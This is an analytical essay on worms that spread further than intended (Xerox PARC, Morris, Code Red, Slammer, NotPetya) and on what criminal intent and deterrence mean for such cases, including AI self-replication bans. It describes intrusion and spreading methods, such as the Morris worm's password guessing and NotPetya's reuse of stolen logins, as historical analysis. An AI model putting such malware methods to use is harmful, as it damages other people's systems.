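# Worms that spread further than their authors intended, and what criminal law can deter

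## What does it mean for a worm to spread beyond its author's intent?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without anyone's help. Each copy makes more copies, so a worm started on one machine can end up running on thousands. Some of the most damaging worms spread further, faster or earlier than their authors seem to have planned. They include the Morris worm, which disrupted the early internet in 1988, and WannaCry and NotPetya, which struck organisations around the world within two months of each other in 2017. These cases are difficult for criminal law, which mostly punishes people for harm they meant or at least foresaw, and which tries to prevent harm by threatening punishment. The same difficulty applies to proposals to ban AI self-replication, meaning an AI system setting up a working copy of itself on other computers.

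*The Internet Worm Incident*, by the Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford, distinguishes worms from viruses by how they run. A worm runs on its own and can pass a full working copy of itself to other machines, while a virus attaches itself to another program and does nothing until someone runs that program. Spafford deliberately left the author's purpose out of the definition because intent and effect are hard to judge with the incomplete information observers usually have.

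### The choices behind a worm

A worm's author has to find a way into other machines, commonly a flaw in widely used software, and decide what the program does once it is inside. The author also sets the worm's targets and copying rate, sometimes in detail. CAIDA, the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis, studied several worms that attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001. The first, Code Red, copied itself only between the 1st and the 19th of each month. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, ran 300 parallel threads to spread itself from most machines and 600 from machines set to Chinese. It took half its targets from addresses whose first number, of four, matched the infected machine's, three-eighths from addresses whose first two numbers matched, and the rest at random.

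A careful author then tests the program under containment, using measures that keep it inside a test environment or a chosen set of targets. Releasing it means letting it run where it can reach other people's computers. After release, the author can control it only in ways already built into the program, so a worm with no stop command cannot be recalled. Restraining a worm usually takes extra work, a point Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) made in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. Slammer, which hit Microsoft database servers in January 2003, fitted into a single small packet of data and sent copies of itself in a simple loop, without waiting for replies. They reckoned that any future worm of that design would probably also copy itself as fast as the network connection allowed, unless its author deliberately limited it.

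### Speed, reach and timing

A worm spreads beyond its author's intent when it copies itself faster, farther or earlier than the author planned. The Morris worm is the standard example of a worm that copied itself far faster than its author seems to have expected. NotPetya began in Ukraine and went on to cripple companies in many other countries. Some analysts think WannaCry escaped before its authors had finished it.

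One fault can lead to another. A worm that copies itself too fast leaves its author less time to notice that it has crossed a boundary, and a worm that gets out early may lack limits that the author meant to add later. An author whose unfinished worm escapes from a test may not have chosen to release it, unlike one who releases a worm after misjudging its copying rate or a boundary.

Calling a worm's spread unintended is a claim about its author's plan, for which the evidence is often limited, and authors have reasons to play down what they wanted. The code can provide some evidence. Moore and colleagues worked out from Slammer which random-number formula its author had probably meant to use, and identified two mistakes that had spoiled it. But this kind of reconstruction shows more about how a program was supposed to work than about how far its author hoped it would spread. Mistakes can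 also limit a worm's spread. Slammer's faulty formula confined each copy to part of the internet's addresses, although many copies together still covered them all. Worms that fall short of their authors' hopes presumably attract fewer investigators, so the famous cases are a skewed sample of what goes wrong.

### Why small errors grow

A worm's spread compounds because each new copy can make more copies. Suppose an author releases a worm on one machine and expects the number of infected machines to double every two hours, but it doubles every 20 minutes.

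| Hours after release | Machines the author expects | Machines actually infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 8 | 262,144 |

A worm that starts on one machine has infected 2^(t/d) machines after time t, where d is the doubling time. The author expected d to be two hours, but it was 20 minutes. After six hours the worm had doubled 18 times instead of three and infected 262,144 machines, 32,768 times the planned total of eight. It had reached eight machines within the first hour. At the expected rate, it would have taken a day and a half to reach 262,144, which is ample time for an author to notice trouble and respond.

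Growth of this kind cannot last, because vulnerable machines run out. When a worm picks addresses at random, more and more of its attempts reach machines that are already infected or lack the flaw. In the simplest model, the number of infected machines, I, grows at the rate r × I × (1 − I/V), where V is the number of vulnerable machines and r is the initial growth rate. The last factor is close to one at the start and shrinks towards zero as the worm spreads. If only 100,000 machines in the example had the flaw, the worm would hold about 72,000 of them after six hours and about 95,000 after seven. This limit doesn't help the author much, because it depends on the number of badly maintained computers and not on the plan for eight machines.

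Real worms have spread faster than the invented one. Code Red's doubling time was 37 minutes, and CAIDA put Slammer's early doubling time at about 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began to filter its traffic within the hour, but by then, as Moore and colleagues point out, it had already infected almost every machine it could. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but the volume of copying overloaded networks, which led to effects including cancelled flights and failed cash machines. When copying itself causes the damage, a mistake in the copying rate also changes how much damage the worm does.

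Even a small mistake can change how fast a worm spreads. Code Red picked its targets with a random-number generator, which needs a starting value called a seed. In the version of 12 July 2001 the seed was fixed, so every copy worked through the same list of addresses in the same order and kept reaching machines that other copies had already infected or could not infect. That version spread slowly and did little harm. A week later a version appeared that was identical except that its seed varied from copy to copy, and it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. It is unclear whether the author meant the first version to spread slowly or made a mistake, but anyone who had used its pace to predict that of the second would have been badly wrong.

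### A runaway without a break-in

The first programs called worms ran at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and one of them got out of control although nobody had broken into anything or meant any harm. Two researchers there described the work briefly in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) and at length in *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982).

PARC had over 100 Alto computers on a local network. At night many stood idle, running a memory test, and the two researchers wanted to use them as if they were one large machine. Their worm consisted of segments, one per computer, and each segment stored the number of computers the worm should occupy. When a segment went missing, another queried address after address until it found an idle machine, which then loaded the program through its ordinary network start-up procedure. Nobody could force an Alto to restart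 over the network, so the worm could run only on machines set up to accept the request. The researchers also omitted code for writing to disk, because users sometimes left their disks in the drives.

Early in their experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight to test these mechanisms. In the morning they found dozens of machines dead. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm loaded itself within moments and crashed the machine again. Some of the computers it could still reach were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had vaguely worried that something like this might happen and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a packet over the network that ordered every segment to halt, and the copying stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

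Shoch and Hupp never established why the worm spread as it did. They guessed that one copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that it crashed each new computer before it could become a working segment. If so, the limit on the worm's size helped to drive the spread. The limit counted only working segments, so the worm never reached its target size and kept searching for another machine. Later they found other ways for a worm to exceed its intended size. If someone briefly disconnected the two halves of the network, with one segment of a two-segment worm in each half, each segment treated the other as lost and started a replacement. When the halves were reconnected, there were two worms. Shoch and Hupp added error checks and a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shut down any worm that grew past set limits. After the test period their worms ran without fault, one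 of them for over a month.

The accident did little harm, because anyone could restart a dead Alto by hand and all the machines belonged to one organisation. It still shows that a worm can run out of control without malice. Shoch and Hupp had an emergency stop because they had vaguely foreseen that something might go wrong and depended on the trust of the colleagues whose computers they were borrowing, and they give no legal motive for it.

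### What the law calls these states of mind

The mental element of a crime, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind that the prosecution must prove. One such state is intention, which means acting in order to bring about a result, as when a driver steers into a neighbour's fence to flatten it. Many laws also treat a result as intended if the person knows it is practically certain, such as the damage to a barrier when a driver smashes through it just to get out of a car park. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for American state laws, classes this second state of mind separately as knowledge. In English murder cases, according to an Oxford University Press study guide, a jury may infer intention only if death or serious harm was virtually certain and the defendant realised it.

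Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of a result, as when a driver overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming. Because the risk must be unjustified, a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient is not reckless if the patient has no safer chance. Oregon Department of Justice (2025) rules still define recklessness much as the *Model Penal Code* does, as the conscious disregard of a substantial risk.

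Negligence is failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A driver who changes lanes without checking the mirror and never sees the cyclist is negligent. Under the *Model Penal Code*, negligence can be criminal only if the lapse is gross.

Strict liability is liability for a result regardless of whether the person intended it, foresaw it or should have foreseen it. The term also covers acts, such as speeding. According to a Cambridge University Press text, drivers commit that offence under English law even if they do not know that they are over the limit. The *Model Penal Code* mostly limits strict liability to minor offences.

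Crimes also differ in whether they require harm. A conduct offence is complete once someone does the forbidden act. *Actus reus in criminal law*, a student guide, gives the example of perjury, which a witness commits by lying under oath whether or not anyone believes the lie. For a result offence, the prosecution must also prove that a particular harm occurred and that the defendant's act caused it, as Saylor Academy's *The Elements of a Crime* explains. Someone who throws a stone at a window and misses has not committed criminal damage, though the throw may amount to an attempt.

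The distinction matters for worms because a person can have one state of mind about an act and another about its result. The *Model Penal Code* applies its mental states to each element of an offence separately. The author in the invented example released the worm intentionally, but may have been reckless, negligent, or neither about the 262,144 infections.

General deterrence means keeping people at large from an act by the prospect of punishment. For example, passengers who hear that inspectors are fining fare dodgers buy a ticket, even if no inspector has ever stopped them. After the 1988 worm, Spafford warned that excusing people because they claim to have meant no damage would do little to discourage repeat offences and might encourage new ones. The drafters of the *Model Penal Code* thought that the prospect of punishment could influence even people who overlook a risk, by giving them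 "an additional motive to take care before acting". They claimed this only "to some extent", and they did not think that negligence should generally be enough for a crime. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* adopts both their reasoning and their doubts.

A fare dodger knows that the fine is for the act they are choosing. The author in the example had considered infecting eight machines, so a penalty for infecting a quarter of a million would have seemed to apply to someone else's crime. If the author never chose the harmful spread, it is unclear what decision the threat of punishment could have influenced.

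## Why did the Morris worm copy itself far faster than its author planned?

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. By the next morning many of them had slowed almost to a standstill. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the ruling in which the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, Morris wanted the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. Instead it installed itself repeatedly on the same machines, until some held so many copies that they could do nothing else.

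The worm could run on Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines that used the Berkeley version of Unix or a relative of it. It had four ways to break in. It exploited a debugging option that many sites had left switched on in their mail program, and a flaw in "finger", a service that gave out information about a machine's users. It also used the lists of trusted machines from which people could log in without a password, and it guessed passwords, starting with users' own names. After a break-in, a short program fetched the rest of the worm from the attacking machine. The new copy then deleted its files, so that it existed only in memory, and took the name of an ordinary Unix program.

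### The check for an existing copy

Morris wanted only one copy of the worm on each machine, because several would slow the machine down and give the worm away. According to the court, the worm was designed to check whether each computer already had a copy and to install itself only if the answer was "no". Morris worried that other programmers would protect their computers by programming them to answer "yes" falsely, so he had the worm install itself anyway on every seventh "yes".

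Within weeks several teams had turned the worm back into readable code, and their account of the mechanism differs from the court's. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, went through it routine by routine, as did Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, who had worked on the worm with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They found the same sequence:

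1. A new copy, already installed and running, began by trying to break into other machines.
2. It then drew a random number. One time in seven it skipped the check altogether, and neither looked for other copies nor answered them for as long as it ran. Spafford called such copies "immortal".
3. Otherwise it tried to contact an older copy on the same machine through a fixed network port. If one replied, the two exchanged set numbers to prove that both were worms, and then a random number each. If the random numbers added up to an even total, the newer copy marked itself to quit. If the total was odd, the older one did.
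4. A marked copy did not quit at once. It first collected its lists of machines and accounts, tried the obvious passwords and tested about ten words from a built-in list against every account.

In the code, every successful break-in put another copy on the machine, and the check for an existing copy settled only which copy would stop later. The court instead described the worm as checking before it copied itself. The court's "every seventh" also suggests a count, but each copy drew a random number, and those that drew a particular value skipped the check. Over many contacts, the court's version and the real one leave about the same number of lasting copies. The real one put a much heavier load on the machine, because even the copies that were going to quit first spent time attacking other computers and guessing passwords.

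The sources agree on the reason for the rule. Spafford, working only from the code, thought it was probably there to defeat a fake worm that an administrator might set up on the port to make real copies quit.

### What one chance in seven adds up to

If each contact with an infected machine has a one-in-seven chance of leaving another lasting copy, the chance that n contacts leave none is (6/7)^n, so the chance that they leave at least one is 1 − (6/7)^n. On average, they leave n/7 more copies.

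| Contacts | Chance of at least one further lasting copy | Average number of further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 54% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 79% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 70 | over 99.9% | 10 |

One in seven was a cautious rate for a machine that the worm reached only once or twice, but the number of extra copies grew with the number of contacts, which Morris underestimated, according to the court. He could have beaten decoys with a much rarer exception. At one in seven, a decoy would have kept the worm out for about seven contacts on average. At one in 70, it would have done so for about 70, which is still no protection on a busy network. A machine that the worm reached 70 times would then have ended up with about one extra copy instead of ten.

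The number of contacts also rose as the copies multiplied. Copies on the same machine shuffled their lists of targets differently, so they tended to attack different computers, and Eichin and Rochlis thought that a machine might spread the worm roughly in proportion to the number of copies on it. Suppose every machine in a network starts with one copy, each copy contacts one other machine an hour, and one contact in seven leaves a lasting copy. The number of copies then grows by a seventh every hour, and after a day each machine holds about 25. If each machine made only one contact an hour, however many copies it held, it would end the day with between four and five. The real worm was less regular, since each copy avoided the machines it had infected for up to 12 hours. Still, an author who assumed a constant rate of contact would have greatly underestimated how fast the copies would build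 up.

Errors during the check also left lasting copies, just as skipping it under the one-in-seven rule did. Eichin and Rochlis found several ways for the check to go wrong. If several copies arrived on a clean machine within a few seconds of one another, all of them looked for an older copy and found none. One then took over the port, and the others failed to get it and could no longer be found. If several arrived while an older copy was running, the first might win the draw. The older copy then closed its connections to the rest, which kept running. On a slow machine, the exchange of numbers could time out, and each extra copy slowed the machine further, making this failure more likely. If half of the copies that attempted the check had failed in these ways, four contacts in seven would have left a lasting copy, so 70 contacts would have left about 40 copies.

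The analysts disagreed about which fault mattered most. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, judged that the immortal copies were probably the main reason machines became overloaded. Eichin and Rochlis mainly blamed the faulty check, whose routines they had both read and run on a test machine, and mentioned the one-in-seven rule only as a contributor. Neither analysis measured how many extra copies each fault produced. If Spafford was right, most of the overload came from a number Morris chose deliberately, whereas on Eichin and Rochlis's account much of it came from programming mistakes he presumably didn't know about.

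### Why shutting machines down did not help

As a second safeguard, Morris expected shutdowns to stop copies from building up. Each copy existed only in memory, so it was erased when someone shut the computer down, which according to the court typically happened every week or two.

The one-in-seven rule could have worked only if contacts were rare. Under that rule alone, a machine restarted weekly would gain, on average, at most one extra copy between restarts if other copies reached it no more than once a day. The actual rate was much higher. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003), a retrospective written 15 years later, estimates that a hundred or more copies could be running on one machine. Under the rule alone, that would take about 700 contacts, though the faulty check would have lowered the figure. Machines were failing within hours of the release, days before most were due for a restart.

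Restarting early did not help either, because it cleared the copies from memory but left the security holes open and the neighbouring machines infected. Donn Seeley of the University of Utah wrote in *A Tour of the Worm* (1989) that a restarted computer was as overloaded as before within minutes. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center spent part of Thursday trying to remove the worm, but their machines kept reinfecting one another. The safeguard worked on one computer at a time, so operators would have had to shut down every infected machine together, or disconnect the machines from each other, to clear a network.

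### What Morris was trying to do

Much of the code fits the aims the court attributed to Morris. Each copy replaced itself with a new process about every three minutes, so that no process built up a conspicuous amount of computing time. Copies also slept between rounds of attacks. Morris disguised the text inside the program and prevented it from leaving a memory dump if it crashed. The worm destroyed no data and contained no instructions for doing so. An author who wanted to bring machines down would have had little reason to hide the program's use of processor time, and no reason to make it check for duplicates.

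Spafford drew much the same conclusion in 1988. He wrote that the worm's author either did not understand how it would spread or did not care, and that the attempt to limit its growth pointed to a lack of understanding. He rated the code as mediocre, the work of someone inexperienced, rushed or sloppy, and thought Morris might have released it too early. But he was sure the author meant the worm to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop. By June 1989 he was more guarded, writing that nobody could infer a motive from the code and that the author might even have intended to clog the internet. He gave no particular evidence for that possibility, and it is hard to reconcile with the check for duplicates. His earlier analysis contains a better reason for doubt. The delay before a marked copy quit and the shuffled target lists both suggest that Morris was willing to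 have several copies on one machine for a while if that helped the worm spread.

Cornell's mail records support the idea that the release was rushed. Eichin and Rochlis report an analysis of them by Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center, a US government body. Someone had been testing the mail attack since 19 October, and on 29 October apparently tried to send the worm itself by a method that could not work. The short program that solved this problem first appears in the records on 2 November, the day of the release. If the records are complete, Morris had a working way into other machines for a few hours at most before the release, which left him hardly any time to watch a group of copies interact.

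Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT, and the court says he did so to hide that it came from Cornell. The earliest evidence about where the worm started was less clear. Cornell's records show a second machine there becoming infected at 5.04 pm, and when Eichin and Rochlis wrote, nobody had examined the infected Cornell machines to settle the question. Hiding the origin shows that Morris expected people to object to the worm, but not that he expected computers to crash.

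Morris also couldn't watch the worm spread. The code was meant to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley after roughly one infection in 15, but the message never went out because Morris had used the wrong type of network call. Spafford wondered whether Morris had planned to run a monitoring program at Berkeley, but thought it equally possible that he wanted to throw suspicion on the university.

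### The warning

When Morris saw how fast the worm was spreading, he contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, and they arranged an anonymous warning. Sudduth posted it to a mailing list for network specialists at 3.34 am on Thursday 3 November, about ten hours after the release. The warning listed three steps that would stop the worm from spreading: repairing or switching off the finger service, removing the debugging option from the mail program, and switching off a service for running commands remotely.

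The message reached MIT's main campus system on Saturday. Eichin and Rochlis report a 20-hour delay at one relay and six more hours after that, but the time stamps they reproduce show a total delay of about 50 hours. The court blamed a clogged network route. More precisely, the relay was out of service for most of the crisis, and many sites had switched off their mail to keep the worm out, which also kept out advice on how to stop it.

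Prompt delivery of Sudduth's message would have helped, although perhaps not much. Peter Yee of NASA had announced the attack on the same list an hour earlier, and by 5.58 am Keith Bostic at Berkeley had posted a repair for the mail program. But Sudduth's message also pointed to the flaw in the finger service, which most of the people fighting the worm did not identify until Thursday evening. With that warning, they could have closed that route more than 12 hours sooner. Many machines were already infected when Sudduth posted the message, though. Administrators would still have had to apply the advice one machine at a time, and they had no command that would stop the copies.

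The warning suggests that Morris did not want what was happening once he knew about it, but it is weak evidence of what he had foreseen before the release. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) recalls that a friend told a reporter the worm was a harmless experiment and had spread because of a programming error. That remark is also weak evidence, because a friend had good reason to describe it that way.

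### What the Cornell inquiry made of it

A commission appointed by Cornell reported in 1989 that Morris had created and spread the worm alone. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* notes that Morris had declined to be interviewed, so the commission could only speculate about his reasons. It suggested that he might have been too absorbed in the program to think about its purpose or effects. Cornell's announcement, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, quotes the commission's description of his conduct as "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and its finding of "reckless disregard" for them. These phrases leave open whether Morris saw the danger and went ahead or failed to think about it, a distinction that matters more in a criminal court than in a university inquiry. The commission did not regard him as a criminal,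 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*.

The commission and the court also disagreed about Morris's purpose. The court accepted that he wanted to demonstrate the weakness of network security. According to *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible*, Geymont's (1989) summary for a Unix discussion group, the commission rejected the argument that he had intended to raise public awareness. A worm built to go unnoticed would have been an odd way to raise awareness unless he planned to reveal it later, and the code does not establish his motive. The evidence that he did not intend the overload is much stronger than the evidence for any particular motive.

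### How many machines, and at what cost

The usual figure for the Morris worm, 6,000 infected computers, began as a guess. On the Thursday evening, a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT officials, who said the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis describe that percentage as "a pure guess", though one that seemed reasonable at the time. Journalists applied the 10 percent to the whole network. Some explained how they had arrived at 6,000, while others reported only that the worm had hit at least that many computers.

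Other estimates are no firmer. Orman's "at least one computer in 20" would mean at least 3,000 on a network of 60,000, and Spafford wrote only of thousands. Infection was also very uneven. According to a report from Stanford, the worm reached most of the Unix machines among the campus's roughly 2,500 computers, while Ohio State escaped because the worm could not run on any of its known machines. Some computers that could not run the worm still slowed down because they kept trying to build copies that would never work.

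The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 for each installation, but a total can't be calculated from this range without a count of installations. The Cornell commission called one estimate from the time, $96 million, grossly exaggerated and self-serving. That estimate would average $16,000 for each of 6,000 machines, although the worm had deleted nothing. Most of the loss was staff time and interrupted work. Defensive measures caused some of the interruption. The Defense Communications Agency closed the links between the military network and the research network for almost a day, and some sites had still not reconnected three weeks later.

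### What Morris chose

Morris wrote the worm to break into other people's computers in several ways. To spread it widely, he had it attack gateways, the machines that connect one network to another, before it tried ordinary machines. He also designed it to be hard to find and remove, and included no command that would have let him stop it. The program would have contained all of these features even if the worm had spread slowly.

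There is no sign that Morris chose the copying rate or the crashes, and both defeated his aim of staying hidden. Orman points out that nobody at the time knew how fast a worm could move between internet systems, because the existing models of computer infection dealt with people sharing software. But it was already known that a worm could get out of hand. Shoch and Hupp had published their account of the runaway at Xerox PARC six years before, and their worms had an emergency stop.

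Morris deliberately included the one-in-seven rule to make the worm harder to kill, but he badly misjudged its effect. Leaving it out might not have saved the network, since the faulty check would still have produced lasting copies, and nobody has established how many.

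## Was NotPetya meant to stay in Ukraine?

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya worm began destroying data on Windows computers in Ukraine, and the same day it disabled companies in many other countries. It demanded $300 in bitcoin, as ransomware does, but paying could not have recovered anything. Symantec's *Petya ransomware outbreak* explains that the "installation key" shown to victims was a random string unrelated to the key that had encrypted the disk. Cisco Talos (2017), Cisco's security research group, judged with high confidence that the attackers wanted destruction, not money.

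The US government blames the Russian military for NotPetya, according to CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, and American prosecutors have charged Russian officers over the attack. Unlike Morris, NotPetya's developers designed their program to wreck computers, and server logs show that they chose when to release it. It is disputed whether they wanted to damage companies outside Ukraine, accepted that they might, or did not foresee it.

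### Entry through a tax program

M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian accounting program that companies use to file tax returns. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), estimates that about a million businesses used it, or 80 percent of those in Ukraine. They included the Ukrainian branches of foreign companies.

The attackers broke into the systems of M.E.Doc's supplier and hid a backdoor in three updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. According to the security company ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), the backdoor fetched hidden commands through M.E.Doc's routine check for new versions. Each request also included the customer's EDRPOU number, which identifies each organisation that does business in Ukraine.

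Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) reconstructs the release from the supplier's logs. On the morning of 27 June someone logged in with an administrator's stolen password and changed the settings of the update server, so that it passed M.E.Doc's requests to a machine the attackers controlled. The diversion lasted from about 9.12 to about 12.31 UTC, when the attackers restored the original settings. Talos saw no organisation become infected outside those hours.

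The attackers could therefore stop the worm from entering new organisations through M.E.Doc, and they did so after three hours and 20 minutes. They had no such control over the copies already running, and Talos knew of no channel for sending those copies instructions. Some companies announced a "kill switch", but according to MalwareTech's *Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017), a security researcher's blog post, it worked only if someone changed files on each machine separately.

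### How far the code could reach

Inside a network, the worm automatically stole login details from the infected machine, used them to log in to others, and copied itself across with ordinary Windows administration tools. Igal Gofman, a Microsoft security researcher, found that it used exploits, which break in through software flaws, only if those steps failed. Microsoft had fixed the flaws in March, but stolen logins still worked on fully updated machines. If an administrator had recently used an infected machine, the worm could gain that administrator's access to other machines. CISA calls this the most effective of the worm's methods in most cases.

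Kryptos Logic's *Petya, Dead but Still Dancing* (2017) and Fox-IT's *Liveblog* (2017) both reported that NotPetya looked for new machines only on internal networks, whereas WannaCry, which struck six weeks earlier, had tried random addresses all over the internet. MalwareTech expected NotPetya to stop once it had finished searching those networks. MalwareTech also found that the worm could in theory have scanned millions of internet addresses from a machine with a public address, if that machine was misconfigured to treat them all as its local network.

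This "internal" spread could reach beyond a single building. According to Symantec, the worm collected the addresses of machines on the same local network, any computer to which the infected machine had an open connection, and any for which it had stored remote-login details. On a domain controller, a server that manages logins for a company's network, the worm also looked up the network's other subdivisions and scanned the machines in each one, according to Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017).

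The worm could therefore cross a border wherever a company had already built a connection across it, and many companies had. ESET (2017) investigated the infections outside Ukraine and found that the affected companies were connected to branches or business partners in Ukraine by VPN, an encrypted link that joins distant networks as if they were one.

### Maersk

The Danish shipping company Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in its Odessa office. Its container businesses shared systems worldwide, and within minutes the worm was disabling computers in offices and ports far from Ukraine. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network. By then 17 of the company's 76 port terminals had stopped working.

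Steinberg and colleagues, drawing heavily on Andy Greenberg's 2018 WIRED investigation, *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History*, describe how Maersk narrowly avoided a worse outcome. The company had about 150 domain controllers, each set up to restore the others if they failed, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. The worm destroyed every one except a controller in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected from the network. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so one employee carried it to Nigeria and another flew with it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months.

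Steinberg and colleagues report that Maersk's IT executives had warned managers about outdated systems and too little segmentation, the division of a network into parts that cannot freely reach each other. The company had planned and budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out. Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) instead stresses that updates to Windows and antivirus software had not protected it effectively. Both accounts can be true, because a stolen login works even on an updated machine, while segmentation would have limited where the worm could use it.

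The report estimated that NotPetya cost Maersk $200 million to $300 million, mostly in revenue lost in July. Some Maersk staff reportedly thought $300 million was too low.

### Merck and the $10 billion total

The American drug company Merck also ran M.E.Doc on a server in its Ukrainian office. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck cyberattack damages don't fall within policy exclusion for hostile/warlike action* (2023), the worm infected 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in all. If it started from one machine and spread at a constant exponential rate, the number of infected machines doubled about every seven seconds during the first 90 seconds, slightly faster than in Slammer's early spread. Nobody could have intervened by hand at that speed. The worm also waited at least ten minutes before restarting an infected computer, so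 the ransom screen appeared only after the copying was largely over.

Merck's factories and other operations stopped. Estimates of its losses differ widely, partly because they date from different years.

| Company | Machines affected | Stated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk | 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers rebuilt | $200–300 million |
| Merck | More than 40,000 | $870 million in an earlier account, more than $1.4 billion in a later one |
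| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | No figure given | $400 million |
| Mondelēz, a snack maker | No figure given | Nearly $190 million |

The higher Merck figure is the company's own, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. The other figures come from Maersk's report and from Steinberg and colleagues.

The usual figure for worldwide damage, $10 billion, is best read as a rough official estimate. It comes from a White House assessment, and Steinberg and colleagues repeat it without a breakdown. The four companies in the table account for between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, about a fifth of the total. The rest would have to cover every other victim, including more than 2,000 Ukrainian companies that police there had confirmed by early July, and perhaps the losses of firms that depended on the victims. American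 truckers, for example, lost tens of millions of dollars waiting for Maersk's containers.

Counts of infected machines are no better. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reports that Microsoft's monitoring found fewer than 20,000, more than 70 percent of them in Ukraine. Merck alone lost twice that number, so Microsoft evidently saw only part of the outbreak and may have missed large corporate networks in particular. Ukraine probably had the most affected organisations, but a few multinationals may have lost more machines than Microsoft detected in all of Ukraine.

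### Signs that the attackers misjudged it

Three days after the attack, ESET argued that the worm had got out of control because its authors had "underestimated" how well it would spread. ESET attributed the worm to a group it calls TeleBots, which had been attacking Ukrainian organisations since at least December 2016. A worm that disabled ports around the world looks like an exception to that history.

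ESET offered little direct evidence that the attackers misjudged how far the worm would spread. Its supporting finding, a hidden control program on M.E.Doc's server, shows how they delivered the worm but not how far they expected it to go. An earlier attack supports the idea better. On 18 May the group had used M.E.Doc to distribute another destructive program, known as XData, which also moved through company networks with stolen logins. It stayed mostly in Ukraine and infected few organisations. ESET later suggested that infections were low because M.E.Doc had released a clean update the day before, which removed the backdoor from most customers' machines. The attackers may have attributed the small result to the program instead, and so expected too little from its successor, which had more ways to spread. That is a guess, but it would explain how experienced attackers could get the scale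 wrong.

The attackers could also have gone wrong by testing on an ordinary company. Suppose an update delivers a worm to 2,000 firms, of which 1,990 have 20 computers each and ten have 40,000 each. The small firms lose 39,800 machines and the large ones 400,000. An attacker who assumed every firm had 20 computers would have expected 40,000 losses, about an eleventh of the actual total. This mistake would have been about the size of a few networks, whereas Morris misjudged how often copies of his worm would meet.

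The way NotPetya got into networks also suggests that Ukraine was the target, since hardly anyone without business there had a reason to install M.E.Doc. Kaspersky's Costin Raiu suspected that the attackers had also used a hacked website, which belonged to the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. NotPetya's authors left out WannaCry's search of the whole internet, although they used one of the same exploits and had seen WannaCry work in May. They may have wanted to limit the damage, but they may equally have seen no need for such a search because M.E.Doc already gave them access to most of Ukraine's businesses.

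The victims in Russia are harder to explain as part of a plan. On the first day the worm hit some Russian banks and Rosneft, the country's biggest oil company, according to Reuters' *Cyber Attack Strikes Airports, Banks, and Oil Giants in Russia and Ukraine* (2017). Symantec ranked Russia third by number of affected organisations, after Ukraine and the United States. Russian military officers would hardly have set out to damage Rosneft, which is state-owned. This shows that they did not want all the damage they caused, but it gives no reason to think they regretted the damage to Danish and American firms.

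### Signs that they expected foreign victims

The attackers had the means to be selective. They could identify the organisation running each copy of the backdoor from its EDRPOU number, and ESET thought that they could have used this to treat each one differently. Talos found the same diversion of M.E.Doc's traffic in the logs for 22 June, so the attackers could have been collecting the numbers for at least five days before the attack. They could have found the branches of foreign companies by looking up the numbers, but nobody has shown that they did this or that they spared anyone. Jake Williams, a former member of the US National Security Agency's cyberwarfare unit, told the Associated Press (2017) that the attack was "targeted indiscriminately at Ukrainian businesses" and the government.

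The worm itself was no more selective. Microsoft, Symantec and Talos describe NotPetya's methods in detail and mention no check of a machine's country or language before copying. CodeRedII had already adjusted its behaviour to a machine's language setting 16 years earlier. Even a crude check would have spared many computers in Maersk's and Merck's offices outside Ukraine.

Gofman called the worm's methods of spreading "sophisticated and well tested". Its authors could still have underestimated them if they tested the worm on a network of their own, which would show how quickly it could take over one company but not how many other countries that company's network reached. But if they had seen it work, they would have known that any multinational with a poorly divided network was at risk.

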